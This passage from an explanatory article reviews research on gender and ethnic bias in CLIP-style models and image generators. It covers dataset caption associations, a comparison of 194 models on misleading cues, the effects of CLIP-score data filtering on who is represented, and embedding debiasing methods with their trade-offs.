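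For dermatologists, two of the four models returned mostly men and two returned mostly women, so the average looks balanced even though none of the models was. We can therefore learn little about one model from an audit of another, even if both have a similar design.

Image generators have the same problem. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that men appeared in 93.0% of generated images for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones.

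### How closely do models follow their captions?

An ideal match score would reproduce any link between caption words and the people pictured. To measure how closely real models do this, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in that dataset. The classifiers labelled 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

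For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", the team took the captioned images that included the word and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They measured CLIP's bias as how much more similar it rated the word to photos of women than to photos of men. A straight line fitted to the shares explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photos, and about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's.

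This is a correlation, but the theory predicts it. The unexplained third could come from indirect links between words, from the training process or from labelling errors. The team couldn't establish a similar relationship for ethnicity, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

The captions also contain more damaging associations. People the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset, and people it labelled as Black appeared with them about one and a half times as often as expected.

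More captions of the same kind won't remove these links. Wang and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in data left gender associations almost unchanged. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that hateful content in LAION's alt-text increased when the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs.

### Testing 194 models on misleading cues

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether larger models or different training data reduce reliance on misleading cues. They compared 194 public models, each trained on one of 24 datasets, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used ImageNet to measure general accuracy and two other tests to measure reliance on cues.

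In CelebA, the model has to decide whether the celebrity in each photo has blonde hair. The misleading cue is the person's sex, because few of the blonde people are men. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A pickup beside a traffic light on a city street therefore has two cues that suggest the wrong answer.

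Average accuracy can hide such failures, so the team used worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Suppose a test has 90 images of sedans on city streets and 10 of sedans on country roads. If a model gets 88 of the city images and 3 of the country images right, its overall accuracy is 91%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%. CelebA has four such groups (two hair colours and two sexes), and UrbanCars has eight.

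The table shows how strongly each factor is related to performance, measured by Spearman's rank correlation.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to do better on ImageNet, but model size barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Dataset size is a useful predictor on all three tests.

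ImageNet accuracy isn't a good predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars either. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. The first did worse than random guessing, which would get 50%.

That doesn't always mean a cue misled it, because a model that tends to answer "country" for every picture will fail on city cars whatever the background. The prompts matter too. When the team replaced their short list of prompts with the 80 templates commonly used for ImageNet, the correlation between parameters and UrbanCars performance rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

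### Do larger models do worse?

The 194 models differ in many aspects of design and data, so correlations across them make it hard to isolate the effect of size. The team therefore found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model.

The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA it did worse by an average of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars it did worse by an average of 4.2 points, though it gained in 12 comparisons, lost in 13 and tied in one.

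The average loss on UrbanCars comes entirely from Google's SigLIP models. In the nine comparisons between SigLIP models, the larger model scored 14.9 points lower on average, while in the other 17 it scored 1.5 points higher. The comparisons also overlap, since a set of three models yields three pairs. Developers therefore can't count on size to fix the problem, though the results don't show that larger models generally rely more on misleading cues.

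This may be because larger models make better use of context. When the background and the second object both fitted the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. It fell to 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong answer. Dataset size correlated with accuracy almost equally in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

CLIP-style models often divide an image into square patches before processing it, and smaller patches seem to help with these scenes. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patches from 16 to 32 pixels across lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. On CelebA, where a face fills most of the picture, the change made little difference.

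### What explains the 25-point gap?

Sarridis and colleagues argue that curation, the selection of better training data, matters more than model size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

The averages can't support that conclusion because they cover different architectures. The DFNDR-2B average is close to the MobileCLIP2 family's on all three tests, so it probably reflects mostly those models. DFNDR-2B also adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering. DFN-2B, a dataset of similar size from the same line of work, lacks that step and averaged only 62.8%.

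A fairer test is to compare standard CLIP models of the same design. The study's matched groups include these worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars:

| CLIP design | CommonCrawl-2.5B | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 69.2% | 66.0% | 70.4% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 70.8% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Large | 48.0% | 72.8% | – |
| Huge | 26.8% | 48.8% | – |
| BigG, the largest | 55.6% | 78.4% | – |

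For the two base designs, the supposedly unfiltered data did slightly better than LAION-2B, whose creators had filtered it by CLIP score. For the three larger designs, LAION-2B led by 22 to 25 points. So the choice of data can make a large difference, but not for every model. The figures for DataComp call for some caution because its two models probably differ in more than patch size. It is the only dataset whose model with 32-pixel patches scored higher on ImageNet than its other model.

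CommonCrawl-2.5B may also have been filtered, because its ImageNet result is surprisingly good for raw web data. The large model scored 77.9% when trained on it, compared with 75.2% when trained on LAION-2B. Gadre and colleagues had reached only 72.3% with a model of that size trained on their whole unfiltered pool.

In the DataComp project, models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B and models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. The models trained on filtered data did much better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%) and ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%). These averages also mix different designs, but they give no sign that filtering for accuracy reliably helps with two misleading cues at once.

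Testing a model before choosing it is safer than relying on its size or its dataset's reputation. Only six of the 194 models were among the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. The best of these, a SigLIP model that was far from the largest in the study, scored 83.1% on ImageNet, 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

### Whose pictures does a CLIP-score filter remove?

DataComp's organisers found that filtering by CLIP score raised average accuracy, but the filter also changes who appears in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) reproduced the filter on a sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs. They kept the 30% with the highest scores (a cosine similarity of at least 0.243) and compared pass rates across groups.

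The dataset has no demographic labels, so the team inferred them. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian" and "Muslim", detected the language of the text and looked up where websites were hosted. They also ran Amazon's face recognition service on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 that contained exactly one face.

Captions with words for LGBTQ+ people passed less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, and captions in non-Western languages passed much less often. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates, though the difference was smaller for English text alone.

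Among the single-face photos, there were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. These figures imply that about 29% of the images of men passed the filter, compared with 25% of the images of women. The effect varied with age. The filter removed more images of older women than of older men, but more of boys than of girls.

Hong's team call this exclusion amplification, meaning that groups that start with fewer images also lose a larger share of them. The pattern doesn't hold for every group. The team estimated ethnicity by comparing images with a database of labelled faces. Images of Asian people had the lowest pass rate, but images of Black and Latino people passed more often than those of white people, by far the largest group.

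The gender results were different for captions. Those containing "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. Many probably passed just because they describe their pictures better than a file name does. Captions containing "queen" also passed more often when they were about women, and those containing "technology" when they were about men.

### How a filter repeats the bias of its model

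CLIP's scores reflect the associations it has learned. Suppose a web crawl contains 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all correctly captioned "doctor". CLIP's scores average 0.25 for the men and 0.24 for the women, because its own training data linked the word more strongly with men. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03.

A threshold of 0.243 would then keep about 59 of the men and 46 of the women. Women's share of the "doctor" photos would fall from 50% to 44%, although every caption was correct. A new model trained on the remaining photos would learn a weaker link between women and "doctor". If developers used that model as their next filter, women's share could fall again.

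Hong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's CLIP may select data that resembles its own training set, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't released that set. They also acknowledge that their results don't prove the cause. Even an unbiased filter would remove more pictures of a group if those pictures came mostly from websites with careless alt-text.

Stock-photo sites also had by far the highest pass rate, about 20 points above the next category of website. This matters to users because the filter will tend to keep generic pictures, such as those of sofas on white backgrounds and of doctors.

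### Learned filters and balanced data

Newer data filters don't necessarily prevent bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter et al., 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured whether each model's embeddings place one group of people closer than another to pleasant words and pictures. The training dataset predicted these associations better than any other factor, while architecture had little effect.

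Models trained on datasets made with sophisticated filters tended to show stronger social associations. Selecting data with a trained neural network, as was done for the DFN datasets, strengthened these associations by an estimated 0.6 standard deviations over the baseline. Yet in Sarridis's study, models trained on DFN-5B had the best average on CelebA and one of the best on UrbanCars. This kind of curation may therefore help models handle misleading cues while strengthening social associations.

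Some of the increase Ghate's team found may be harmless. Their 26 tests include checks for whether models treat flowers as more pleasant than insects and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons. Most people make those associations, and models with better general performance made them more strongly. For gender, better models associated men more strongly with pleasantness, the reverse of the human tendency the researchers expected.

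Developers can also balance the data so that, for example, men and women appear equally often with each occupation. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *CLIP the Bias* that balancing tends to improve classification but can hurt retrieval. The loss in retrieval isn't inevitable, though. When they combined balancing with a quality filter and a newer SigLIP model, the share of MS-COCO images with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86% to 87%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77% to 77.5%.

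### Removing gender from an embedding

Developers who can't retrain a model can change its embeddings instead. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for doing this that needs no training and no labelled photos.

For the query "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several versions for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The method averages the embeddings for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Both averages encode the concept of a doctor, so the subtraction removes it and leaves a direction that represents gender.

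Removing everything along this direction would make the query equally similar to both groups, but it would also move the embedding further from its original meaning. Lian's team measure that damage as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. Their formula finds the point where

$$\frac{\text{gender component left}}{\text{original gender component}} = \frac{\text{damage}}{\text{damage from full removal}}$$

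Suppose a toy embedding for "doctor" is (0.96, 0.28), where the second number is the gender component. Removing that component completely gives (1, 0), with a damage of 0.04. The formula gives about (0.994, 0.108), with a damage of 0.015. It removes 61% of the gender component and does 39% as much damage as full removal.

The team applied the method to image and text embeddings and tested it on two collections of captioned photos, Flickr30K and COCO. The groups are men and women in Flickr30K, and combinations of gender and skin tone in COCO. To measure skew, they divided each group's share of the top 1,000 results by its share of the whole collection. Skew is the logarithm of the largest ratio, averaged over queries and multiplied by 100. The table also shows how often the right photo for a caption ranked in the top five.

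| Method | Flickr30K skew | Flickr30K, right photo in top five | COCO skew | COCO, right photo in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 20.3 | 91.0% | 13.4 | 83.8% |
| Lian and colleagues | 11.8 | 90.4% | 10.1 | 81.1% |
| CLIP-clip | 11.7 | 87.7% | 9.9 | 76.1% |

On Flickr30K, a skew of 20.3 means the over-represented sex typically appeared about 22.5% more often than its share of the collection would predict. The new method reduced this excess to about 12.5% and lowered retrieval accuracy by only 0.6 points. On COCO, it reduced skew less and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. CLIP-clip, an older method that deletes the parts of an embedding most closely tied to gender, reduced skew about as much as the new method but lowered accuracy far more.

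The ideal for these scores is the collection's own mix of people. If 95% of the people in a collection are women, a search that returns 95% women scores as having no skew, but the brochure designer still gets very few male nurses. Scores for the top 1,000 results may also differ from those for the first page, which is all that many users see.

The method had a larger drawback in an image generator. Lian's team applied it to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated pictures for 34 occupations. Their imbalance score fell from 47.9 to 39.7, meaning a typical split between the sexes went from about 84:16 to 78:22. When the prompts specified a gender, the pictures still showed it about as often as before, but an automatic score for how well they matched their prompts fell from 32.8 to 24.2. The mathematical guarantee limits how far an embedding moves, but it doesn't limit how much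 worse a search engine or generator becomes.

A search for "sofa" doesn't need correcting for gender, so *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects only some queries. Its system adjusts the text encoder to favour under-represented groups only when a query's best match is nearly as similar to descriptions of demographic groups as to the query itself.

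In the team's tests, an older method that changed every query lowered one CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. The selective method raised it to 70.4%, and gender skew on a separate set of photos of people fell from 0.478 to 0.053. The accuracy gain may have little to do with bias, because the system also adjusts the model to match a larger version of CLIP. The system has to run several training steps for each query and then reset the model, which would slow every search.
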